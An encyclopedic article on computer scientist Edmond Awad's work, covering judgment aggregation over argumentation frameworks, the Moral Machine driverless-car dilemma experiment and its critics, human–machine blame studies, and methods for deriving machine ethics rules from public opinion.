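# Edmond Awad's career and work, from argumentation theory to computational ethics

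## Syria and Abu Dhabi, to 2015: how a group can judge conflicting arguments

Edmond Awad is a Syrian computer scientist who studies how to combine many people's judgments into one, and how much that combined judgment should count when engineers design machines. He is best known for the Moral Machine, a website opened in 2016 where visitors choose between two outcomes of an unavoidable driverless-car accident. His earlier work, in Abu Dhabi, was in logic and voting theory. He studied what a group should conclude when its members have heard the same conflicting arguments and disagree about which to accept.

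Awad received a bachelor's degree in informatics engineering from Tishreen University in Syria in 2007. He then took a master's in computing and information science (2011) and a PhD (2015) at the Masdar Institute, a research university in Abu Dhabi that is now part of Khalifa University. The Uehiro Oxford Institute, where he is a research associate, and the University of Oxford's *Dr Edmond Awad* list the subject of his doctorate as interdisciplinary engineering, while other biographies list it as argumentation and multi-agent systems. He received a second master's, in media arts and sciences, from MIT in 2017 and stayed at the MIT Media Lab as a postdoctoral associate until 2019. He then joined the University of Exeter's economics department and data science institute, and later also held positions at the Alan Turing Institute and the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. By August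 2023 he was a senior research fellow at Oxford, on secondment from Exeter, according to ALL DIGITAL's *Edmond Awad* (2023).

His main collaborator in the early years was Iyad Rahwan. According to MIT Media Lab's *Iyad Rahwan*, Rahwan was an associate professor at Masdar before he went to MIT to head the Media Lab's Scalable Cooperation group, which Awad also joined. Awad's first major paper grew out of a short 2010 paper on collective argument evaluation by Rahwan and the Argentine researcher Fernando Tohmé. In MIT Media Lab's *Meet the Labbers* (2017), Awad described this period as "something more theoretical".

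### A murder case with three possible verdicts

The theory starts from a simplification that the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed in 1995. Dung ignored the content of arguments and recorded only which arguments defeat which others. The resulting argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a defeat relation. One can draw it as a graph with an arrow from each argument to every argument it defeats.

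Awad, Booth and colleagues (2014) explain the idea with a murder investigation in *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation*. Argument a1 is that the suspect was at a party that day, a2 is that evidence places him at the crime scene, and a3 is that the law should presume him innocent. He cannot have been in both places, so a1 and a2 defeat each other, and a2 also defeats a3.

A labelling marks each argument in the framework as accepted (in), rejected (out) or undecided (undec). Most labellings make no sense. For example, accepting both the party argument and the crime scene argument is contradictory, and rejecting the presumption of innocence without accepting any argument against it is unjustified. A complete labelling rules out both mistakes by requiring that an argument is in exactly when all its defeaters are out, and out exactly when at least one defeater is in. All other arguments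 are undec.

The murder case has three complete labellings. If a1 is in, a2 is out, so nothing that is in defeats a3. That makes a3 in, and the suspect goes free. If a2 is in, a1 and a3 are both out. If an investigator cannot choose between the party and the crime scene, all three arguments are undec. The definition does not favour any of the three labellings, so reasonable people can reach different verdicts from the same evidence.

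If three detectives work the case, one may believe the party story while the other two believe the suspect was at the crime scene. Deciding what the team as a whole should think is a problem of judgment aggregation, which means combining several people's judgments on connected questions into one group judgment. Economists and philosophers had studied this problem for propositions that are either true or false. Arguments can also be undecided, and the defeat relation means that the judgment on one argument constrains the judgments on others. The detectives are like jurors after the lawyers have finished arguing. They agree on which arguments have been made and which defeat which, and they only have to evaluate them.

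### The plurality rule

The detectives could settle their disagreement by voting on each argument separately. The plurality rule gives each argument the label that received more votes than either of the other two. For the detectives, it returns a1 out, a2 in and a3 out, each by two votes to one. Two of the three detectives held this same labelling, so the rule causes no problem here.

Awad and his co-authors adapted conditions from voting theory to see how far the rule can be trusted. The ten most important conditions are considered here.

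| Condition | Requirement | Plurality rule |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | There is an answer for every combination of complete labellings | Fails when votes tie |
| Collective rationality | The group's labelling is complete, as each voter's had to be | Fails |
| Independence | The group's label for an argument depends only on the votes on that argument | Meets |
| Anonymity | It makes no difference who cast which vote | Meets |
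| Non-dictatorship | No single voter's labelling always becomes the group's | Meets |
| Unanimity | If all voters submit the same labelling, the group adopts it | Meets |
| Supportiveness | An argument gets a label only if at least one voter gave it that label | Meets |
| Weak systematicity | Two arguments with the same pattern of votes get the same label | Meets |
| Strong systematicity | As above, and the three labels are also on an equal footing | Meets |
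| Monotonicity | A winning label still wins if more voters switch to it | Meets |

Eight out of ten is a good score, but the failure on ties is hard to repair with a tie-break. The first version of *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014) examines the possible tie-breaks. Labelling every tie undecided violates supportiveness, because one vote for in and one for out then produce a label nobody chose. It also privileges undec over the other labels, which violates strong systematicity. Letting a chairperson decide violates anonymity. Still, Awad and colleagues regard ties as a minor inconvenience. They are much more worried about collective rationality, because a group that has voted is usually expected to reach a position that makes sense.

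### How three consistent voters produce an inconsistent group

The counterexample needs five arguments. Arguments a1 and a2 each defeat argument c. Arguments a1 and b1 defeat each other, and so do a2 and b2.

In an invented example, three people sit on a hiring committee. Let c be "we should hire this candidate", a1 "her references are poor", b1 "her references are good", a2 "she lacks the licence" and b2 "she has the licence".

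| | a1 (poor references) | b1 (good references) | a2 (no licence) | b2 (has licence) | c (hire) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | in | out | out | in | out |
| Voter 2 | out | in | in | out | out |
| Voter 3 | out | in | out | in | in |
| Plurality | out | in | out | in | out |

Each voter's row is a complete labelling. Voter 1 objects to the references, Voter 2 objects to the missing licence, and Voter 3 has no objection and wants to hire. The bottom row, which records the committee's majority decisions, is not complete. The committee has decided, by two to one each time, that the references are good and that she has the licence. It has also decided by two to one not to hire her, although it accepts no argument against hiring her. In a complete labelling, c must be in when both its defeaters are out.

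Apart from the story and the letters, this counterexample comes from the paper. It is related to what philosophers call the discursive dilemma, in which majority votes on logically connected questions contradict each other. Here, two members form a majority against c, but they have different reasons, and the committee votes down each reason.

The rule does prevent the group from accepting two arguments when one defeats the other. Suppose b defeats a and the group accepts a. Everyone who accepts a must reject b, so b has at least as many "out" votes as a has "in" votes. Everyone who accepts b must reject a, so a has at least as many "out" votes as b has "in" votes. Since the group accepted a, a has more "in" votes than "out" votes. It follows that b has more "out" votes than "in" votes, so the group cannot have accepted b. The voters' individual consistency therefore gives the group some protection,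 though not enough.

### Why a better voting rule does not help

Awad and his co-authors proved four theorems that leave little hope of designing a rule without the plurality rule's defect. According to each theorem, there is at least one argumentation framework on which no rule can meet a certain set of conditions together.

- If the number of voters is a multiple of three, no rule meets universal domain, anonymity and strong systematicity.
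- If the number of voters is even, no rule meets those three conditions and collective rationality.
- If the number of voters is even, weakening strong systematicity to weak systematicity does not help, provided the rule must also meet unanimity.
- If the number of voters is a multiple of three, no rule meets weak systematicity, anonymity, collective rationality and supportiveness, even if the rule is allowed to give no answer when votes tie.

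The last theorem is the most troubling, because it is the only one of the four that does not rely on ties. Its proof uses the hiring committee's votes. Under any rule that meets anonymity and weak systematicity, an argument's label can depend only on how many votes each label received, and in the same way for every argument. Arguments a1, a2 and c each received one vote for in and two for out, so the rule must give all three the same label, but no label works. It cannot be in, because a1 defeats c and the group would be accepting both. It cannot be out, because c may be out only if a1 or a2 is in. Undec would give a complete labelling, but nobody voted for it, and supportiveness forbids a label with no votes.

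Something has to be given up, and the natural candidate is voting on one argument at a time, which independence and both kinds of systematicity require. Awad and his co-authors question the need for independence here, since the defeat relation already makes the arguments depend on each other. They kept it because it is standard in the theory of judgment aggregation, where it has a role in the study of dishonest voting. On this reading, the theorems are less about whether groups can be reasonable than about what groups lose by ignoring how their questions are connected.

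The theorems also do not apply to many frameworks. The plurality rule always gives a complete labelling if no argument has more than one defeater that could be undecided. It also does so if the graph divides into separate parts and, within each part, the label of one argument fixes the labels of all the others. The murder case meets both conditions, which is why the plurality rule worked for the detectives. The hiring case meets neither, since c has two defeaters that can each be accepted or rejected. Forbidding undecided votes removes every kind of inconsistency except the one in the hiring case, where an argument is rejected although none of its defeaters is accepted.

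*Judgement aggregation in multi-agent argumentation*, the journal version, appeared online in the *Journal of Logic and Computation* in August 2015, the year Awad earned his doctorate. He wrote much of the paper while visiting the University of Luxembourg, where his co-author Richard Booth then worked.

### Rules that nobody has to disown

Martin Caminada and Gabriella Pigozzi had already given up independence in 2011, when they designed three rules whose outcome never contradicts any individual voter, a property Awad's papers call compatibility. If one voter accepts an argument, the group will not reject it, and if one voter rejects it, the group will not accept it. The sceptical rule starts by accepting or rejecting an argument only when every voter does. The credulous rule starts by doing so when some voters do and the rest are undecided. Both rules then withdraw any verdict that the remaining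 verdicts cannot support. The super credulous rule takes the credulous rule's result and adds any verdicts that follow from it.

Compatibility leads to indecision. Applied to the hiring committee, all three rules return undec for all five arguments, because at least two members disagree about each one.

Awad, Caminada and colleagues (2016), in *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)*, tested the three rules differently, assuming that each voter likes their own labelling best and prefers other labellings the closer they are to it. Closeness can plausibly be measured in several ways. One can count disagreements, or say that one labelling is closer than another only if its disagreements are a subset of the other's. One can compare single arguments, or bundles of arguments whose labels always move together. Undec can be as far from in as out is,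 or halfway between in and out. Combining these choices gives eight versions of what voters might want.

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no available alternative would suit somebody better without suiting anybody worse. The sceptical rule gives Pareto optimal outcomes under all eight versions. The credulous and super credulous rules do so under the subset versions, but can fail to when voters count disagreements. This is an advantage for the sceptical rule, but its outcome is compared only with labellings that commit to nothing beyond what every voter committed to, whereas the other two rules' outcomes are compared with every labelling that contradicts no voter. The sceptical rule also leaves more questions open, so a group that needs an answer may prefer one of the others.

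A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by lying about their views. All three rules fail this test under nearly every version of the preferences. But lies under the sceptical rule are benevolent, meaning that any lie that benefits the liar also benefits the other voters. This is because the group can adopt only verdicts that every submitted labelling contains. A lie helps the liar only if it leads the group to settle more questions, and any verdict the group then reaches agrees with the other voters' honest votes.

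### Asking people which rule they prefer

The plurality rule satisfies independence and unanimity but not collective rationality or compatibility, while the reverse is true of the three compatible rules. There is no mathematical way to decide which properties matter more, so in spring 2015 Awad and Rahwan ran an experiment with Caminada, the psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon and Thomas Malone of MIT's business school.

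For *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2017), Awad, Bonnefon and colleagues recruited 400 US residents online. Each read six short stories about a committee of ten. In one, a government committee had to decide whether to stock up on medicines against Mexican flu. A virologist had called the flu a threatening pandemic. Some journalists said that the virologist had a financial interest in the companies making the medicines, and the virologist's employer denied it. Participants saw how many members accepted or rejected each of these two claims about the virologist. They then chose whether the group should conclude that the government should stock up (the plurality outcome) or that the group was undecided (the compatible outcome). An undecided group would pass the question on for further investigation.

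Three of the six stories involved harm to an individual, such as banning a football player for three games, and three did not. Participants were split at random into eight groups, one for each combination of committee vote and story wording. The committee voted either 6 to 4 or 9 to 1. The story had either no extra sentence or one of three: a reminder of the decision's consequences, a statement that every member would have to defend the decision, or a statement that every member would share responsibility if the decision proved wrong.

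Overall, 64% of answers followed the plurality principle. The preference for the plurality outcome was statistically significant in 11 of the 16 conditions formed by combining the eight groups with the two kinds of story, and no condition showed a significant preference for indecision. Support was 68% when nobody stood to be harmed and 59% when somebody did. It was also significantly weaker when the minority was large. Participants were almost evenly split when the vote was narrow and an individual stood to be harmed.

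Awad and colleagues note that these figures are evidence about outcomes, not voting rules, because participants never saw a rule explained and other rules could have produced the same two options. A limit that matters more for the theorems is that the plurality option was sensible in every story, with the conclusion accepted and the arguments against it voted down. Nobody had to judge a case like the hiring committee, in which the majority's verdicts contradict each other. The experiment therefore shows that most people will overrule a minority to get a decision, but not that they would accept an irrational decision.

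The sentences about defending the decision and sharing responsibility made no detectable difference, and this result fit least well with the case for the compatible rules. Caminada and Pigozzi had recommended those rules partly because every member can defend the outcome in public, so a duty to defend it should have made indecision more attractive. Awad and his co-authors suggest that participants may have been weighing two discomforts. If the committee overrules a minority of m out of N members, those m must defend a decision they opposed. If it declares itself undecided, all N must defend an indecision that none of them voted for. The plurality outcome therefore causes less total discomfort whenever defending indecision is more than m/N times as uncomfortable as defending a decision one opposed. That fraction is four tenths for a 6 to 4 vote and one tenth for a 9 to 1 vote.

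## MIT, 2015 to 2019: building the Moral Machine and reading its results

Awad already had a doctorate when he became a master's student in Rahwan's Scalable Cooperation group. He told MIT Media Lab in 2017 that after years of theory he wanted to do "something that is more relevant to the real world". He also liked that he could combine computer science, philosophy and psychology, which he thought would have been difficult in a traditional department.

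The idea for the Moral Machine came from Rahwan, Bonnefon and the psychologist Azim Shariff, who had been asking people whom a driverless car should sacrifice in an unavoidable accident. Most respondents preferred a car that would kill its own passenger to save ten pedestrians, but they did not want to own one. *Inside the Moral Machine*, by Awad and Sohan Dsouza, a colleague in the group, traces the website to a conversation in a bakery near MIT, where the three men were planning a follow-up. Rahwan then took the idea to Awad and Dsouza. All five designed the experiment, and Awad and Dsouza built the site and collected the data, with help from their lab mate Pai-Ju Chang.

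The site opened on 23 June 2016, the day the earlier study appeared in *Science*, and crashed within half an hour. Awad and Dsouza were flying to Chicago that day and made the first repairs in the taxi from the airport. They had modelled the site on personality quizzes so that people would share it, and in October it reached the front page of Reddit twice. Once answers had arrived from most of the world, Joseph Henrich and Jonathan Schulz of Harvard joined to help compare cultures, and Richard Kim of the Media Lab worked on the country data. In *Making a moral machine* (2018), an interview by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, Henrich said that Rahwan and Awad "did most of the heavy lifting".

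Awad's master's thesis, *Moral Machine* (2017), asks how engineers could build a society's values into driverless cars. He thought that ethicists could spot moral hazards but seldom stated their expectations in a form anyone could program, and that engineers could not always describe their systems in terms ethicists use. The thesis studies two parts of the problem: how people divide blame between humans and machines, and how researchers can find out which values the public wants machines to have.

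### What a visitor sees

A visitor sees two side-by-side pictures of a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car will kill one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. Each group has one to five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that includes a baby, two doctors, a criminal, a dog and a cat. After 13 dilemmas, the site shows visitors which character they spared most often and how their priorities compare with other people's. They can then fill in a survey about themselves.

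The dilemmas vary nine factors. Six concern who is in the two groups:

- humans or pets
- more characters or fewer
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or large people
- people of higher or lower social status

Each session contains two dilemmas about each of these six factors and one completely random dilemma. The other three factors can vary in any dilemma: which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The six kinds of dilemma allow 1,421,927 different line-ups. Each line-up has 18 versions, because there are two options for the car's course, three for who is in the car and three for the crossing signals. That makes about 26 million dilemmas, so hardly any visitor would see the same one twice.

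### How random variation reveals a preference

A single choice reveals little about a visitor's reasons. If a visitor spares a girl crossing legally and lets the car hit a jaywalking old man, the reason could be age, sex, the law or a dislike of swerving. Researchers can separate these reasons because the dilemmas vary randomly. Across many dilemmas, the young group is in the car's path about as often as the old group, so a dislike of swerving helps both groups equally and cancels out when researchers compare them.

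The invented numbers below show how this works for 2,000 dilemmas about age.

| | Visitors spare the young | Visitors spare the old |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on course saves the young (1,000 dilemmas) | 775 | 225 |
| Swerving saves the young (1,000 dilemmas) | 715 | 285 |
| Total | 1,490 | 510 |

Visitors spared the young in 74.5% of the dilemmas and the old in 25.5%, so the effect of age is 49 percentage points. The effect of staying on course can be calculated from the same choices. Visitors stayed on course 775 + 285 = 1,060 times, or 53%, and swerved 47% of the time, a difference of 6 points. The numbers in the table are made up, but both differences match the real results.

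Passengers cannot jaywalk, so the researchers compared passengers with pedestrians only in dilemmas without crossing signals. The method estimates the crowd's preferences one factor at a time, much as the plurality rule is applied to one argument at a time, so the average preferences may not match any visitor's views.

### What 40 million decisions showed

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, *Nature*, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, made by about 2.3 million users between the site's launch and 20 December 2017. Biographies of Awad give larger numbers because the site stayed open. His MIT Media Lab biography, written after he had moved to Exeter, gives over 4 million users, and ALL DIGITAL gave over 10 million in August 2023. The counts may not all use the same definition, since Awad's thesis already reported over 3 million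 visitors in May 2017.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more characters over fewer, and the young over the old. The weakest was for staying on course, and the next weakest was for sparing pedestrians over passengers. Visitors also favoured women, fit people, people of higher status and people crossing legally. Among individual characters, they spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman most often, and they spared the dog more often than the criminal.

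The ranking of the nine factors depends partly on the design. A dilemma about age always set younger people against older people, so age could always influence the choice. On a real road, both groups might be the same age. The researchers estimate in the paper's supplementary information that giving equal weight to dilemmas between similar groups would halve the effects of age (from 49 points to about 25), sex, fitness, status and species, and increase the effects of the law, being a passenger and staying on course. They had added a few dilemmas of this kind but left them out of the main results, arguing that including them would make the comparison between factors unfair.

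The 492,921 users who completed the survey differed little by age, sex, education, income, politics or religion. Men favoured women less strongly than women did, for example, but both favoured them. Countries differed more. The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, described each by its nine preferences, and grouped the most similar ones. Three clusters emerged:

- **Western:** North America and much of Europe.
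- **Eastern:** many East Asian and Islamic countries, including Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.
- **Southern:** Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

The preferences for sparing young people and people of high status were weakest in the Eastern cluster and strongest in the Southern one. Southern countries also favoured women and fit people especially strongly, but their preference for humans over pets was weaker than in the other clusters. The preferences for sparing people who were crossing legally and for sparing pedestrians over passengers were similarly strong in all three clusters.

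The differences between countries followed some familiar economic and cultural measures.

| Where countries had more of this | Visitors more strongly favoured |
|---|---|
| Individualism | Larger groups, and the young |
| Rule of law and income per person | People crossing legally |
| Economic inequality | People of higher status |
| Good health and survival prospects for women | Women |

People in countries culturally closer to the United States also gave answers closer to those of Americans. These correlations are moderate, between about 0.3 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Awad and his colleagues do not claim to have found their causes.

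### Who answered, and what they could say

The site's users were self-selected. Of the roughly 586,000 who gave usable personal details, only 27% were women, and most users who completed the survey were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues checked how much this mattered in the United States by reweighting the answers to match the population's sex, age, income and education. The direction and order of the effects stayed the same, except for the small preference between pedestrians and passengers. They also argued that unreliable data would be unlikely to correlate with known cultural differences, as theirs did, and that their users resembled the people likely to buy driverless cars first.

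These replies help, but reweighting cannot correct for traits nobody measured. A young graduate who enjoys an online quiz about fatal accidents may think differently from one who closes the page. The correlations are stronger evidence that countries differ than that the site measured any one country's preferences accurately. The paper warns policymakers not to treat its data as conclusive evidence of what societies want.

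In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued that the Moral Machine made people appear to want unequal treatment because it forced them to kill one group or the other. When they ran studies that also let people ask for equal treatment, most people did so. According to *How morally egalitarian are we?*, an article in the science magazine *Cosmos*, they added that the Moral Machine's result contradicts well-documented preferences for treating people equally.

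In a reply in *Nature*, Awad and his co-authors accepted that the way researchers measure preferences can change the results, but maintained that policymakers would still benefit from knowing what citizens prefer when a car cannot save everyone.

The forced choice alone does not explain the age effect. Visitors who thought age irrelevant could decide on other grounds, such as always staying on course, and would then have spared young and old equally often. Most visitors must therefore have seen some reason to save the younger person. But someone can save a child when one of two people must die and still object to a car programmed to rank people by age. The Moral Machine measured whom people would save, while Bigman and Gray measured attitudes toward such programming, which are closer to what a regulator would need to know.

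Other researchers have tested how stable the choices are. Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues modelled seven studies on the Moral Machine in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* (2019), collecting over 12,000 decisions in the United States and Denmark. In the first study, a car had to kill either one passenger or one pedestrian. Participants with five seconds to decide sacrificed the pedestrian 21.5% of the time, compared with 36.5% for those with thirty seconds. Those who imagined being the pedestrian sacrificed the pedestrian 22.8% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who imagined being the passenger.

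Some of these results agree with the Moral Machine's. Most participants spared the pedestrian, and which outcome required a swerve had no significant effect. Adding a second passenger nearly doubled the odds that participants would sacrifice the pedestrian, which fits the preference for saving more lives. However, whether the second passenger was a child had no significant effect, which is surprising given the large effect of age on the website. The sizes of the Moral Machine's effects may therefore depend on its set-up, in which an onlooker decides without a time limit.

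### Would a car ever face such a choice?

Many critics thought the dilemmas too far-fetched to matter. The site is based on the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. Awad and Dsouza quote a machine learning researcher who said that "the trolley problem wasn't critical even for trolleys". *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) criticises using such puzzles to score how ethically algorithms perform, and calls their application to driverless cars perhaps the most common misuse of a thought experiment in AI.

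Awad and Dsouza replied that they never meant anyone to program cars with the data. They wanted to start a public conversation about what people expect of the cars. In *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, an interview six years after the launch, Awad conceded that cars will not face these exact dilemmas but said they will still distribute risk. People might reasonably object if driverless cars crashed less often than human drivers but 80% of their crashes involved cyclists.

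The cyclist example is a good reason to study how cars distribute risk, but a weaker defence of the Moral Machine's data. Every death on the site was certain, and the car could always identify who was a child or a doctor. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that this is technologically unrealistic and says it kept the project manageable. Someone who would save two people over one when the deaths are certain may not have a clear view of how much extra risk a car should impose on a passenger to give a cyclist more room.

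### Trolleys and charities

The website also had a "Classic" section with three versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a person can divert the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five. Loop is similar, except that the side track leads back to the five, so the five survive only because the one person's body stops the trolley. In Bridge, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone in front of it.

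Awad, Dsouza, Shariff, Rahwan and Bonnefon published the results in 2020 as *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*. In every country, people found the sacrifice most acceptable in Switch, less so in Loop and least so in Bridge. They took this shared order as a sign of basic features of human thinking rather than local norms. The level of acceptance varied, however, and people were more likely to reject the sacrifices in countries where friends and partners are hard to replace. One possible explanation is that refusing to sacrifice someone shows that a person is a trustworthy friend, which matters more where new friends are hard to find.

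Awad also co-created MyGoodness, a website that applied a similar format to charity. Visitors chose between different ways of giving, which showed whom they would rather help. The site collected judgments on over 3 million such dilemmas, according to TORCH's *New St Cross Special Ethics Seminar*, an Oxford event page.

### When a human and a machine share the blame

Many cars do only part of the driving, so a crash can involve mistakes by both the human and the machine. For his thesis, Awad asked 973 US residents about crashes in which a car killed five pedestrians when it could have killed one. In some scenarios, the car drove itself while a human monitored it, as with Tesla's Autopilot. Participants blamed the human in these cars more than the driver of an ordinary car. They held manufacturers most responsible for cars in which a human drives but the machine can override the human. Awad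 worried that crashes caused by such overrides would turn the public against automated driving.

In a follow-up study, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), Awad, the psychologist Sydney Levine and colleagues replaced the choice between five deaths and one with driving errors that killed a pedestrian. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved. In others, the main driver made a mistake and the second driver failed to correct it. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and participants rated blame and responsibility from 0 to 100.

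When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver about equally whether it was a human or a machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. In the first study, with 786 participants, a machine that drove badly scored 68 for blame if its monitor was another machine, but 57 if its monitor was a human. Participants rated humans and machines as equally competent, so doubts about the machine's ability did not explain the difference.

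Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards manufacturers, and that national safety rules might work better than leaving standards to the courts. They saw the same pattern in the first fatal Autopilot crash, in May 2016. Neither the car nor its driver braked, and the press spread an unfounded rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. The crash is only weak support, because it is a single case and the paper also uses it to motivate the research.

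The final version of the study, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020, added two experiments in which both drivers made mistakes. Participants again blamed the human more, by about 11 points in an experiment with 375 people but by less than 3 points in one with 2,000. The direction of the bias is therefore clearer than its size, and a 3-point gap might make little difference to a jury.

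## Exeter, 2020 to 2022: what public opinion should count for, and computational ethics

Awad moved from MIT to Exeter in 2019 as a lecturer in economics. The Moral Machine had shown that researchers could collect moral preferences by the million, and much of what Awad wrote over the next three years concerned what to do with them. He had already helped develop one answer at MIT, which gave the public a large say.

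### A model that votes on the public's behalf

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues argued that machines can make ethical decisions even though ethicists disagree about the right principles. Awad was one of the seven authors, four at MIT and three at Carnegie Mellon University. Their system has four steps.

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes. The authors used 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors, or about 14 each.
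2. The system learns a model of each voter. It gives a weight to every feature of an outcome, such as the number of victims or their ages, so that the outcomes the voter chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.
3. It averages the weights to make a single model of the public.
4. When a car meets a new dilemma, the system uses this model to work out which outcome would win a vote. It does so only if the car has no technical way out and the law does not settle the matter.

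In the invented example below, a car can spare either two jaywalkers or one law-abiding pedestrian.

| | Weight per person | Extra weight if law-abiding | Score: spare two jaywalkers | Score: spare one law-abiding pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| Average | 1.67 | 2.67 | 3.33 | 4.33 |

The car spares the law-abiding pedestrian because Voter 3's strong preference outweighs the mild preferences of the other two voters, who would have spared the jaywalkers.

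The authors proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters in the fourth step, even though different rules often produce different winners. Their model adds random variation to the scores, which in effect creates a population of imaginary voters. In that population, the outcome with the highest average score wins or ties for first place under any rule that treats all voters alike, treats all outcomes alike and never penalises an outcome for gaining support.

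However, the theorem applies to the imaginary voters, after the averaging has settled the disagreements between the real ones. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined how fairly the averaging settles them, using a simple model of a majority and a minority with identical preferences within each group. Their formulas imply that a minority of 25% wins about 20% of disputes if the two groups disagree on half of all dilemmas, and only about 9% if they disagree on five out of six. If each group can misreport its preferences to gain influence, either no stable outcome exists or the majority wins every dispute.

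Coordinated lying is unlikely on a website with millions of visitors, but the first result holds even when everyone is honest. However, this minority would fare worse under an ordinary majority vote on each dilemma, because it would never win.

The system is also somewhat at odds with Awad's later statements. The authors write that it began when they realised the Moral Machine's data could serve "to automate decisions" as well as to understand people. In *Engaging people in this discussion will increase trust*, Awad blamed "clickbaity headlines" for the belief that his team planned to program cars with the data. The two accounts are compatible if the system was only a demonstration, but the critics had some reason for their suspicion.

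### Turning majority answers into a rule

Awad's next method gave experts a larger role. *An approach for combining ethical principles with public opinion* (Awad, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) begins with a failure of expert advice. In 2016 the German government set up a commission on driverless cars. One of the commission's rules prohibits offsetting victims against one another, then adds that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Awad and his co-authors thought that experts find it hard to commit to one option when every option is defensible, and that the public could help.

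Two of the co-authors, the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson, had long worked on extracting ethical principles from example cases, and had used one such principle to guide a robot that cares for elderly people. The fourth author, Beishui Liao of Zhejiang University, had worked with them on the formal definitions.

In their method, experts first choose the features that may matter. Researchers then write dilemmas that systematically vary those features and ask the public to judge them. The majority's answer to each dilemma becomes a case, and a program searches for a rule that fits all the cases. A machine can follow the resulting rule, and people can read it as a policy.

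The paper's simplest example is a robot whose patient refuses to take a medicine. The robot can accept the refusal or notify the doctor, and each action gets a score for preventing harm, providing benefit and respecting the patient's autonomy. From a set of such cases, the program might learn that the robot should notify the doctor in two situations:

- Notifying is at least 1 point better at preventing harm.
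- Notifying is at least 2 points better at providing benefit, and at most 1 point worse for autonomy.

The robot would then respect a refusal that costs the patient a little comfort, but not one that causes harm.

The authors tested the method on real answers to 16 dilemmas from the Moral Machine. Each dilemma set two people of one sex against one person of the other, with one side crossing legally and the other illegally. Half involved adults and half children. The table shows the scores for one dilemma, with negative numbers for duties that an action violates.

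| Duty: spare more | Continue (spares one jaywalking woman) | Swerve (spares two law-abiding men) | Advantage of swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persons | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Females | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Adults | 1 | 2 | +1 |
| Law-abiding people | −1 | 2 | +3 |
| Males | −2 | 2 | +4 |
| Young people | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most visitors swerved, so the rule must accept the numbers in the last column and reject the same numbers with their signs reversed. The program starts with conditions so loose that every action passes, then tightens them until all the actions the majority rejected fail. If the tighter conditions also exclude some of the majority's choices, the program adds an alternative set of conditions that those choices meet.

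The data consisted of about 15,500 answers from about 1,200 people. In all 16 dilemmas the majority spared the law-abiding side, even in the eight where this meant saving one person instead of two. On the website as a whole, the number of people saved mattered more than legality, but the authors did not expect such a special subset to match the overall results. They summed up the policy as "spare the legal over the illegal" and suggested that it could help with the question of when a car may protect its driver at the expense of pedestrians, which the German commission had left open.

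The rule the program learned is more complicated than that policy. It allows an action that is at most 2 points worse on legality and at most 1 point worse on sparing the young, provided the action is either at most 3 points worse on sparing females or at least 2 points better on sparing males. The condition on legality alone reproduces all 16 majority decisions. The conditions on sex and age are by-products of the program's search, but they could change what a car does in a new dilemma.

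The authors also ran the search in the opposite direction, starting with strict conditions and loosening them, to find a more readable policy. The worked example in their April 2020 manuscript uses decisions from an invented policy instead of the visitors' decisions, and the resulting rule places no effective limit on legality. When the same procedure is applied to the majority's actual choices, the rule is clearer, requiring an action to be at least 3 points better on legality and allowing it to spare at most one fewer person. This rule supports the authors' summary better than the one they printed.

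Argumentation, the subject of Awad's doctorate, plays almost no part in the method. Liao and the Andersons had first published some of the method's definitions in a paper on argumentation, but Awad and colleagues decided that an argumentation-based approach would be needlessly complicated. Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues later took that approach in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (2025). Their program treats ethical principles as assumptions that arguments can attack. It lists the possible resolutions of a dilemma and lets the user decide how serious a violation to accept.

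The problem behind the doctorate still arises, because the majority settles each dilemma separately, as the plurality rule settles each argument separately, and the answers may be inconsistent. The 16 dilemmas form eight pairs. The two dilemmas in each pair differ only in which side dies if the car swerves, and the six duties do not cover that difference. If the majority had spared the law-abiding side in one dilemma and the jaywalkers in the other, no rule based on those duties could have fitted both.

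### Why ask the public?

In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, an article for computer scientists, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) defended the Moral Machine, which they had designed. They agreed with their critics that policy experts, rather than referendums, should settle ethical trade-offs. But they argued that experts need to know what the public prefers, whatever they decide. Experts may accommodate the public's preferences, or use them as a tie-breaker when they cannot agree. If they reject those preferences, they need to anticipate the opposition and explain their decision.

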